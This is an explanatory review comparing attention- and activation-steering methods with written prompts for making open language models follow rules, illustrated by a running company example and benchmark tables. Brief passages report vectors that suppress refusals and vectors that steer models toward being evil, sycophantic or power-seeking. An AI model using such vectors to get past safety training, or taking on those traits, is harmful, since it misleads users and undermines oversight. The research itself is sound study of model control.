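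Suppose the unsteered probabilities are 40% for a comma, 30% for "and" and 1% for "Hope", and that a replacement for the comma needs an unsteered probability of at least 20%. Steering all 32 layers makes "Hope", a word repeated from rule 3, the most likely next token, but it falls below the threshold. Steering 16 layers makes "and" the most likely, and it meets the threshold, so the model avoids the comma.

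The test also limits what steering can achieve. In the earlier three-token example, "and" (24%) was less than half as likely as the comma (67%), so DIRECTER would skip the steering and the model would write the comma. The method can correct a violation only when an alternative is already likely enough to pass the test, while a mask blocks the comma however likely it is.

### Results on format and accuracy

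Kang and Kim's main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They created GSM8K-Format, in which the model must answer school maths problems in JSON, with separate scores for the format and the final number. All figures are percentages, and "tuned" marks the settings that did best on IFEval.

| Method | IFEval, all constraints met | GSM8K-Format, correct format | GSM8K-Format, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
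| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks around the rule | 75.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

The untuned versions of PASTA and SpotLight oversteer severely. They follow formatting rules almost perfectly but give far fewer correct answers. DIRECTER avoids this, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two methods. Kang and Kim chose PASTA's attention heads with only 10 or 11 examples per benchmark. They had to rebuild SpotLight from its description and treated a target of 30% as its default, while *Spotlight Your Instructions* used 10% throughout. The tuned version of SpotLight also uses 10%, so it is the fairer baseline. DIRECTER beats it by 2.5 points on IFEval.

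Few-shot prompting nearly matches DIRECTER on GSM8K-Format without access to the model's internals. It helps much less on IFEval, where the rules vary from prompt to prompt and a few fixed examples can't cover them all.

Absolute IFEval scores are hard to compare between studies. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5% in Kang and Kim's tests but only 42% in SpotLight's, even though SpotLight used the more lenient loose scoring. Both teams had another model rewrite the prompts, so differences in rewriting may explain part of the gap.

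Some of DIRECTER's gain may also have little to do with the rule. The method raised accuracy on IFEval, averaged over prompt-level and instruction-level scores, from 77.5% to 81.8%. Scaling the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens still raised it to 79.2%, although that figure varied by about a point between runs. DIRECTER's gains on other models were mostly smaller, from 0.3 points on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 3.2 on Qwen2.5 3B.

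DIRECTER generates about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model. Ranking the layers also increases the time to the first token from 0.03 to 1.16 seconds, which matters most for short replies.

### When attention steering is practical

Steering helps most when a model ignores a rule that it could follow. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested SEKA, which amplifies only the parts of an attention key that indicate relevance. It finds those parts by comparing keys from synthetic prompts with relevant questions to keys from prompts with irrelevant ones, and a validation set determines which attention heads to steer. In a task of replacing "he" and "she" with "they", an adaptive version of SEKA raised Gemma3-4B's score from 41.3 to 93.8 out of 100. Qwen3-8B already scored 98.0 without steering, so the same method added only 1.7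 points.

The rule must be in the prompt, and someone must mark where it is. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) points out that PASTA relies on users to do this, which is easy for a fixed system prompt but harder when users mix rules into their requests. When Kang and Kim had Llama-3.1-8B find the rules itself in IFEval's original prompts, DIRECTER's gain shrank to 2.2 points (74.4% to 76.6%). In one case, the model marked the task, "ask them to go and vote", instead of the rule, "in all lowercase letters".

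Highlighting text helps only when it is selective. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Models tend to overlook passages in the middle of such a list. Highlighting only the middle passages greatly improved accuracy when the answer was there, while highlighting all 30 sometimes made this tendency slightly worse. A developer with a 100-page policy would therefore still have to work out which clauses matter for each request.

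All these methods need access to the model's attention scores or keys, so they can't be used on models available only through a text interface. Developers who use those models can still put asterisks around a rule, but the effect is unpredictable. Asterisks raised Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score by 1.8 points but lowered the scores of all three Qwen2.5 models that Kang and Kim tested.

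## Can a rule be turned into a change in the model's activations?

Activation steering can apply a rule without its text in the prompt, whereas attention steering can only strengthen a rule that is already there. A developer measures how the rule changes the model's activations on some example requests, then makes the same change on new requests.

### From one contrast pair to many

Turner and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 as Activation Addition. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote about something else. As *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes, the steering vector comes from a single contrast pair. Computing it therefore takes very little work, but the vector contains every difference between the two prompts, including unwanted ones.

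Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages over many pairs. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, write the vector as the difference between two means:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

The $a_i$ are activations from examples that show a behaviour, and the $b_i$ are from examples that don't. In the examples for a sycophancy vector (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear), each question has two answers, A and B, one of which is sycophantic. The datasets assign the letters at random. If the sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would partly be a vector for writing "A", because averaging removes only differences that vary from pair to pair.

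This approach makes most sense if concepts correspond to directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as overwhelmingly supportive, but adds that models store many features in overlapping directions. A vector built from a limited number of pairs can therefore also pick up features that happen to occur with the target.

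### A vector for a written rule

Most early work steered broad traits such as sentiment or sycophancy. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the same approach works for narrow rules such as "use no commas". Their method has five steps, shown here for rule 1 of the running example:

1. Pair each request with a copy that also says to answer in lowercase.
2. Run the model on both and record the residual stream at the last token of the input. In a chat model, this is usually the marker that opens the assistant's reply.
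3. Average the differences over all $N$ pairs and scale the result to length one. If $x_i^+$ is the activation with the rule and $x_i$ the one without it, then
$$u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^+ - x_i)$$
4. Choose the layer at which to steer.
5. On a new request, replace the state $x'$ at that layer with $x' + c\,u$ at every token position, where
$$c = \bar{z} - x' \cdot u, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^+ \cdot u$$

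The product $x' \cdot u$ is the projection of the state onto $u$, which measures how far the state already lies in the rule's direction. The target $\bar{z}$ is the average projection for inputs that contain the rule, so $c$ is the remaining distance along $u$ from the state to that average.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, a current state of $(2, 1)$ and a target projection of 5. The current projection is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so $c = 5 - 2 = 3$. The new state is $(2, 1) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)$, which has a projection of 5. A state with a projection of 6 would get $c = -1$ and move back to 5, whereas adding a fixed strength of 3 would raise its projection to 9.

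Ogasawara and colleagues use the same idea in their parameterized steering, which sets a state's position along the vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. The two approaches worked about equally well in most of their single-trait tests, but setting the position worked much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B chose the truthful answer 63.0% of the time without steering. Adding the full truthfulness vector oversteered the model and lowered this to 43.5%. Limiting the strength to a range that worked on training data gave 54.0%, and setting the position within such a range gave 84.0%.

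### How much data the method needs

Stolfo and colleagues' whole procedure needs more than a handful of contrast pairs. They used GPT-4o to remove the rules from IFEval's prompts and recombine the remaining requests with each formatting rule. This produced about 450 synthetic examples per rule, which they used to compute the vectors and to validate them.

To choose a layer for each formatting rule, Stolfo and colleagues steered at several layers and scored the replies on 96 validation examples, eight per rule. A program checked whether each reply followed its rule. As a quick test for gibberish, they used the small model GPT-2 to measure each reply's perplexity, which is low when a text is easy to predict. Repetitive text has very low perplexity, so they rejected any layer that produced even one reply below a threshold (or, for models without instruction tuning, more such replies than without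 steering). Of the remaining layers, they chose the one with the highest compliance. If none beat the unsteered model, they did not steer for that rule.

The best layer to steer varied a lot. For the lowercase rule, it was layer 18 of Phi-3 when the prompt did not state the rule and layer 30 when it did. In Gemma 2 2B, it was layer 17 without the rule in the prompt and layer 7 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, no layer helped when the prompt stated the rule. A developer therefore has to search for the best layer again for every model and rule.

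### Results for format, length and words

Stolfo and colleagues tested four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B) on 163 requests with formatting rules. With neither the rule in the prompt nor a steering vector, the models complied about 10% of the time, because some replies follow a rule by chance, for example by containing no commas. The vectors alone raised this to about 30%. With the rule in the prompt, compliance was 60–90% before steering, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

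Results varied widely around this average. For rules about letter case, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B complied more often with the vector alone than with the written rule alone. Steering worked poorly for the rule that a response end with a given sentence, because the contrast pairs asked for many different closing sentences and their average can't specify any one of them. The company in the running example always wants "Hope this helps!", so it could build the vector from pairs that all use that phrase, though Stolfo and colleagues did not test this. Steering barely improved compliance with two other rules, which required a title in double angle brackets and an answer chosen from three fixed phrases. In some of these cases, the vector pushed the model so strongly towards the required symbols that it wrote strings of angle brackets.

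Length limits need a different approach, because building a separate vector for every possible limit would be impractical. Stolfo and colleagues built one vector for conciseness from instructions such as "be concise" and set its strength by hand. The table shows how Phi-3's reply to a request for a film plot changed.

| Steering strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
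| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The vector makes replies shorter but doesn't specify a number of sentences, so it works best with a written limit. When prompts set a maximum of one to five sentences, applying the vector at a strength of 20 significantly increased compliance at all five limits. Vectors for exact sentence counts also helped in four of five cases.

For a rule about a particular word, 20 requests with and without the instruction were enough to build a vector. Adding the vector for including a word made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B use it more often. To ban a word, subtracting that vector worked much better than adding one built from the instruction not to use the word. Adding the latter often made the word more likely, apparently because the difference in activations reflects the instruction's mention of the word more than the ban. When a prompt asked for the steps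 to document something in a business program and banned the word "step", the unsteered model wrote "By following these steps". With the vector for including the word subtracted, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

The vectors also transfer from instruction-tuned models to base models. Stolfo and colleagues added vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the corresponding base models, and compliance with formatting rules rose whether or not the prompt stated the rule. In the 2B base model, the transferred vectors worked better than vectors from the base model itself. The results cover only pairs of the same size and family, where the activations have the same length and are probably organised similarly.

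### Where the activations come from

Stolfo and colleagues read the activations just before the reply begins, while other methods read them from texts that already show the behaviour. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice matters. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, using many emoji or refusing. They changed only the source of the activations and kept the same methods for turning them into vectors and adding those vectors to the model. A reply counted as a success if a judge model rated it as readable and showing the target behaviour.

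The table gives the average success rate in percent for each source.

| Text used to collect activations | Last token only | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and compliant reply | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Compliant reply only | 21.6 | 19.8 |

The best source for an emoji direction was a prompt that asked for emoji, with activations read just before the model had written any. Text full of emoji was among the worst sources. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful information lies at an "execution boundary", where the model is about to start or continue the behaviour. This could explain why averaging activations across tokens works fairly well for a prompt with a reply. The average includes many points where the model was about to add another emoji, while the last token comes when the reply is over.

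Ye and colleagues also tested reading the activations closer to the target behaviour. To steer towards dogs, they gave the model an instruction to mention dogs, three examples, and the start of a reply that broke off just before the word "dog". Reading the activations at that point gave the best results in all three models. They then improved the vectors by subtracting the activations for a matched text that has the same ending but doesn't call for the target behaviour. This removes what unfinished replies have in common.

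These findings support Stolfo and colleagues' choice of the last input token. They also suggest an easy experiment for "Hope this helps!", which is to collect activations right before the phrase instead of at the start of the reply. However, each success rate is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer with less validation data should expect lower rates. The ranking also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the instruction, question and reply did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt (52.7% against 50.6%).

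### Steering only when a condition holds

Rules 1 to 3 apply to every reply, so the company can always add their vectors, but rule 4 needs a condition. In conditional activation steering, or CAST, Lee and colleagues combine the refusal vector $v$ with a condition vector $c$ that represents a type of request. While the model processes the prompt, the program projects the activation $h$ onto $c$ and calculates the cosine similarity between $h$ and the projection, which is high when $h$ points in nearly the same direction as $c$. It adds $\alpha v$ only if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

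Suppose $c = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = 0.5$. An activation of $(3, 4)$ has the projection $(3, 0)$ and a similarity of $3/5 = 0.6$, so the program adds the refusal vector. An activation of $(1, 4)$ has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.24$, so the model answers normally.

With CAST, the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model refused about 91% of harmful prompts, up from about 46%, and only about 2% of harmless ones. CAST can also combine or reverse conditions. Combining a vector for hate speech with one for adult content gives the rule "if the request is about either, refuse", and reversing the condition for legal advice makes the model refuse everything except legal questions.

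The method needs examples that meet the condition and examples that don't, both to build the condition vector and to find the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups. For rule 4, the examples that don't meet the condition would have to include harmless legal questions. If they were all recipes, the vector would probably detect the subject of law, and the assistant would then refuse to define "lease".

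Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, change how the model responds once the condition is met. Their method, SafeSteer, has a separate vector for each category of harm, which points from the average activation for unsafe texts to the average for safe ones. The vectors are meant to produce safe replies that stay on the subject. When asked for insults about a pale person, the steered model suggested saying "Are you okay?" because the person might be unwell.

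SafeSteer needs texts labeled by category, but it doesn't need labels for whether each reply is safe. One version also discards the half of the text pairs whose activations differ least, because the model may not have separated the harm from the topic in those pairs. In its best configurations, SafeSteer cut the base model Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies, as judged by GPT-4, from 80–92.5% to zero in three categories. The replies were usually less coherent, though the loss was smaller when the safe texts were ordinary instructions rather than harmless versions of the unsafe questions. SafeSteer's formula has no gate like CAST's, so a developer must still decide when to add each vector. It also wouldn't enforce rule 4 as written, since the company wants the assistant to decline. It would suit a softer rule, such as giving general information without telling the tenant what to do.

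FineSteer, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes both parts:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\, g(h)\, v(h)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the overall strength, the gate $g(h)$ sets how much to steer for this request, and $v(h)$ is a vector made for the request. To build the gate, Weng and colleagues collect requests that should trigger steering and find the few directions in which their activations vary most. For a new request, they subtract the average activation and calculate the share of what remains (measured as squared length) that lies along those directions. With a single direction, this share is the square of a cosine similarity, so the gate is close to a version of CAST's test with several condition vectors. Below the threshold, the gate fades out instead of switching off. If the threshold is set so that 5% of the training requests fall below it, a new request that scores higher than only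 2.5% of them could get $(2.5/5)^2$, or a quarter, of the full strength.

FineSteer builds $v(h)$ by sorting the differences between good and bad replies into clusters and mixing the cluster averages in proportions that depend on the request. A good reason to use several vectors is the evidence, cited in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, that even refusal occupies a cone of several dimensions rather than a single direction. Weng and colleagues report a 7.6% improvement for Llama-3 on TruthfulQA, with little effect on ordinary requests.

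FineSteer requires more supervision. It needs labelled requests, each with a preferred and an undesired reply, and it trains small modules that set the proportions and refine the result. The language model stays frozen, but a company with such data is close to having a training set for fine-tuning.

### Adding several rules together

If each rule has a vector, the simplest way to apply four rules is to add all four vectors. Earlier attempts to merge several behaviours into one vector had largely failed, so Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best. In Phi-3, steering for both a format and a shorter reply improved compliance with both instructions. The same was true of steering for lowercase and against a banned word, a pair close to rules 1 and 2 of the running example.

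Vectors interfere when they point in similar directions. If two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.87, adding the first to the model's activations also moves them 0.87 units along the second. Ogasawara and colleagues found this similarity in Llama 2 7B Chat between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems.

Steering vectors can still interfere with each other when the program sets the activation's position along each vector instead of pushing the activation along it. Take $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, a starting state of $(0, 0)$ and a target projection of 5 on both vectors. Setting the first projection gives $(5, 0)$. This state has a projection of 3 on $u_2$, so setting the second adds $2u_2$ and gives $(6.2, 1.6)$. The projection on $u_1$ is now 6.2 instead of 5. Reversing the order would make the projection on $u_2$ miss its target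 instead. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore use the steering vectors as coordinate axes. They represent each activation as a set of coordinates, one per trait, plus a remainder that stays unchanged. The program can then set one coordinate without changing the others, so the order no longer matters.

This reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. In one test, the goal was to make a model warm but not sycophantic. The figures are percentages of answers that showed each trait.

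| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth, simple addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, with separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Even the best method left the model much less warm than before. The geometry may not be the only obstacle. Ogasawara and colleagues found hardly any examples in their data that were warm without being sycophantic, so the vectors may also partly mix the two traits.

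Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested simple addition on larger models, from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B. They used vectors for answering in another language, answering briefly and suppressing refusals, each added at its own layer. The language and refusal vectors combined well and, on average, beat the corresponding written instructions in all four models. Combining the language and brevity vectors generally worked less well than written instructions.

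The weaker result matters more to a company with formatting rules, because models aren't trained to resist instructions like "answer briefly in German". They are trained to resist instructions not to refuse, so prompting is a weak baseline for any combination that includes suppressing refusals. One reply that Kang and colleagues present as a success for language and brevity also has basic grammatical mistakes in its short German sentences.

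Kang and colleagues think the angle between vectors explains the difference. The vectors for language and for suppressing refusals are almost perpendicular, while those for language and brevity overlap slightly in later layers. That fits the results, but with only three behaviours it's hard to tell whether the angle is the cause. The overlap may come from the number of tokens a language needs, which affects length, rather than from any shared behaviour.

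### Do directions correspond to rules?

Adding vectors relies on two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, which Chris Olah set out in 2024. Under composition as addition, a state with two features is the sum of their vectors. Under intensity as scaling, a longer vector represents more of the same feature. Stolfo and colleagues' results fit both fairly well, since using two vectors together enforced two rules, and a stronger conciseness vector generally produced shorter replies.

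*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives a counterexample to each. Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each vector's numbers step by step until the model was likely to produce the desired replies. The training also penalised straying too far from the unsteered model.

In his first experiment, a single vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and only towards that task. One of the tasks was to write with a negative tone. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of its effect, a longer vector should have made the model more negative, not steered it towards another task. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered the model well towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

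This can happen because the computation after the steered layer is non-linear. Many units in the feed-forward blocks respond only when their input passes a certain level, so a larger change in the same direction, or the sum of two changes, can activate different units.

An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt searched for vectors with strange properties, so finding some may be weak evidence about vectors made by averaging a model's own activations. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, since the mean of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object. He also points out that trained vectors steer better than averages while preserving the quality of the text. He thinks anyone who believes naturalness matters should define it precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he accepts that such a definition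 may exist.

His reply convincingly defends the counterexamples, which show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning. But they don't establish how often the meaning of an ordinary vector varies, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may behave linearly. Doubling the strength of the company's lowercase vector probably doesn't turn it into a vector for something else, but the company can't infer this from how it built the vector.

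Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* also gives more direct evidence that ordinary steering vectors don't isolate concepts. It compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations into many separate, often interpretable features. If a vector represented its concept, the matching feature should be among its main components. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The autoencoders may partly explain this result, since their features also only approximate what the model uses.

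A vector can be useful to someone who only wants the rules obeyed, even if it doesn't represent anything in particular. Hewitt advises expecting complicated effects from any intervention and relying on thorough tests. In the running example, this means testing the lowercase and no-comma vectors together, at the strengths the company will use, even if each has passed a test alone.

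## Does activation steering work better than stating the rule?

Activation steering usually doesn't work better than stating the rule if the rule is exact. In most direct comparisons, a model follows a formatting rule far more often when the prompt states it than when a steering vector replaces the instruction. On broader goals, such as a personality trait, the best trained methods match or slightly beat prompting, though often with more side effects. Combining steering and prompting tends to work best. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so these findings may not hold for much larger models.

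### How researchers score the comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, created the benchmark that most later work uses. Each test gives the model an ordinary request and a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model should answer the request while working the concept into the reply. A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), for relevance to the request ($R$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

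$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/R + 1/F}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three scores is zero.

If the request is for an egg recipe, an essay about the bridge that never mentions eggs gets 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The average of these scores is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. A perfect recipe that doesn't mention the bridge also gets 0 overall. A good recipe with a passing mention of the bridge might get 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. A method therefore can't make up for irrelevant or incoherent answers by steering more strongly toward the concept.

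Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of the layers they steered in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The steering methods had up to 144 model-written examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five requests per concept and used five others for the test.

Prompting beat every other method. On Gemma 2 9B it scored 1.075, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained on example replies, and 0.322 for a vector made by subtracting average activations. The averaging method was among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a vector that works well for detecting a concept can still work poorly for producing it.

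However, Goyal and Daumé (2026) point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that AxBench rewards adding the concept even where it makes no sense. A company would rarely want a model to mention bridges in a recipe, so AxBench is a better measure of how forcefully a method can push a topic than of how well it enforces a rule.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did even worse than averaged vectors in AxBench, scoring 0.191 on Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a wide, shallow network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Its encoder turns an activation $x$, a list of a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list $z$ of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the number of active features.

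Each feature $f$ has its own direction $d_f$ in the decoder. To steer, a developer sets that feature to a chosen value $\alpha$, runs the decoder, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, the whole procedure amounts to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

If a baseball feature has a value of 20 and the developer sets it to 300, the activation moves by 280 times the baseball direction. This is activation steering with a ready-made vector, so the developer doesn't need examples of baseball to find the direction. But someone still has to identify the baseball feature among perhaps 131,000.

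Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad feature labels caused much of the poor result. Wu and colleagues had used labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic, and looked for features that were active mainly on posts with a given tag. They kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums scored about the same as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute.

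Jørgensen and Hansen state in their subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but prompting still did better. Prompting's scores also rose with the new labels, perhaps because a model understands "baseball" more easily than an automatic description of a feature. The steering method is also harder to call label-free, since people had to supply the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see its main use in research, where changing a feature can confirm what it does.

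### Why a prompt is hard to match

Prompting does so well partly because developers train chat models to follow written instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte looked for a more specific reason in the activations. They took replies a model had written under an instruction and ran each one through the model twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without. Subtracting one set of activations from the other shows what the instruction changed at each token.

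In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The same was true of other traits and models. An ordinary steering vector changes the activations by the same amount at every token. Stolfo and colleagues' method varies the amount, but only to bring each token to the same target, so it doesn't match the uneven effect of a prompt either.

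Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), calculates a separate strength for each token from the activation $h$ at that token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. Training determines $z$, $w$ and $b$. With $\alpha = 1$, the method changes nothing at a token where $h \cdot w + b$ is −2, and adds $3z$ where it is 3.

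Each training example has two otherwise identical prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and the reply to the prompt with the instruction. For each personality trait, ten replies to every combination of five instructions and 20 questions gave 1,000 replies. Judge models removed replies that were incoherent or lacked the trait, so PSR learns only from cases where prompting worked. Training then adjusts the numbers until the steered activations match those the prompt produced. It can instead make the reply more likely, without matching activations. No person has to write an answer, but the method needs a judge and a training run for each behaviour.

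When PSR steered every layer, it beat prompting on AxBench by 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma 2 2B and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9B model. The gains came from expressing the concepts more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and set the strength so that replies were as coherent as prompted ones. PSR expressed the traits slightly more strongly than prompting in two Llama models and much more strongly in Qwen2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). A single averaged vector scored only 29 to 35.

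Varying the strength by token explains only part of this improvement. Much of it seems to come from training on what a successful prompt does. A constant vector at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt in the same way, scored 1.053 on AxBench with the 9B model and beat PSR on the personality test with Llama 3.2 3B. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers may redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens.

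### Exact rules are harder than broad goals

PSR did less well on the formatting rules from IFEval. The table shows the percentage of rules followed, averaged across rule types. The PSR figures are for the version trained to make compliant replies more likely.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' vectors | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
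| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Rule in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Rule in the prompt plus PSR, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

PSR works much better than the older vectors and roughly as well as prompting in three models, but it scores 14 points lower than prompting in Gemma 2 9B. For several types of rule, training barely reduced the gap between PSR's activations and the prompt's. In those cases, shifting activations in one direction probably can't reproduce the prompt's effect.

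The test is also a little unfair to PSR, which has only one vector for each type of rule. Five of the 12 types include a detail that changes from request to request, such as the number of sections. Without those five, the all-layer version beat prompting in three of the four models.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test that closely resembles the running example. They used five verifiable constraints: answer in lowercase, write exactly one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!". They built a vector for each rule from 1,014 questions, each with and without the instruction, then steered the model on new questions without stating the rule. A reply had to pass a program's check and be judged coherent and relevant by another model.

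| Model | No steering | Best internal method | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

The internal methods did best on lowercase. On ending with "Hope this helps!", they all scored 0% in every model. Stolfo and colleagues had built their vectors for closing sentences from many different sentences, so a vector for one fixed phrase might have done better. Cai and colleagues' pairs always used the same phrase, but that didn't help, probably because a constant push can't make the model write an exact phrase once, at the very end.

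These results show that simple vectors are a poor replacement for a written rule, but the comparison doesn't test whether they would help a model that also has the rule in its prompt. It also leaves out PSR, which can steer more strongly at some tokens than at others and might therefore do better on a fixed ending.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of specificity with their benchmark, SteerEval. At the broadest level, the model might have to express autonomy. At the middle level, it has to do so in a certain manner, such as by describing its decisions as its own. At the narrowest, it has to use a particular expression, such as "self-authored". The scores combine concept, relevance and fluency, as in AxBench, but run from 0 to 4. The table shows the results for personality goals in Gemma 2 9B.

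| Level | Prompting, no examples | Averaged vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad goal | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Manner | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Exact wording | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Both vectors work well for broader goals. When the goal is a particular expression, the averaged vector fails almost completely. The trained vector, which learned from pairs of matching and non-matching replies, keeps some control in Gemma, but its score drops below 0.9 in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the steering strength doesn't reliably help. At the narrowest level, the concept score often stays low even after the rest of the answer has got worse.

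This may explain some of the disagreement about activation steering. Researchers who test a rule like "be more independent" can find that vectors work as well as prompts, while those who test one like "use this word" find that vectors hardly work. Most of the company's rules are like "use this word".

### Tool use and mathematics

Cai and colleagues also tested tool-using agents, which must call the right tool, ask for missing information, or decline if no tool fits. On single requests, one vector scored 42.0% on the first decision in Qwen3 8B, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But when the steered agent received the missing information or tool, it completed the task 16.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the prompted agent. In the other two models, prompting was well ahead on the first decision too.

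In conversations with several turns, the best internal method was slightly ahead of prompting in all three models, at 10.5% against 9.5% in Qwen3, 7.0% against 4.7% in Llama and 1.2% against 1.0% in Gemma. The lead in Gemma is a single conversation out of 600. The comparison also favours steering because it sets the best of several internal methods against one prompt. Even at their best, both methods failed in about nine out of ten conversations, which is too often for an agent to be of much use.

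For mathematics, Cai and colleagues built vectors from 160 MATH500 problems, using the difference between GPT-5.1's correct solutions and the steered model's own attempts. On other MATH500 problems, the best vector raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. They then tested the same vectors, without further tuning, on problems from the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 competitions.

The gains did not carry over consistently. In Qwen3, every internal method improved MATH500 accuracy and none improved AMC accuracy, but one raised the AIME score from 10.0% to 26.7%. In Llama, the same method raised AMC accuracy from 25.0% to 35.0% but lowered the AIME score from 6.7% to 3.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME changes amount to five more correct answers in Qwen3 and one fewer in Llama. Prompting was no more dependable, and lowered MATH500 accuracy in two of the three models.

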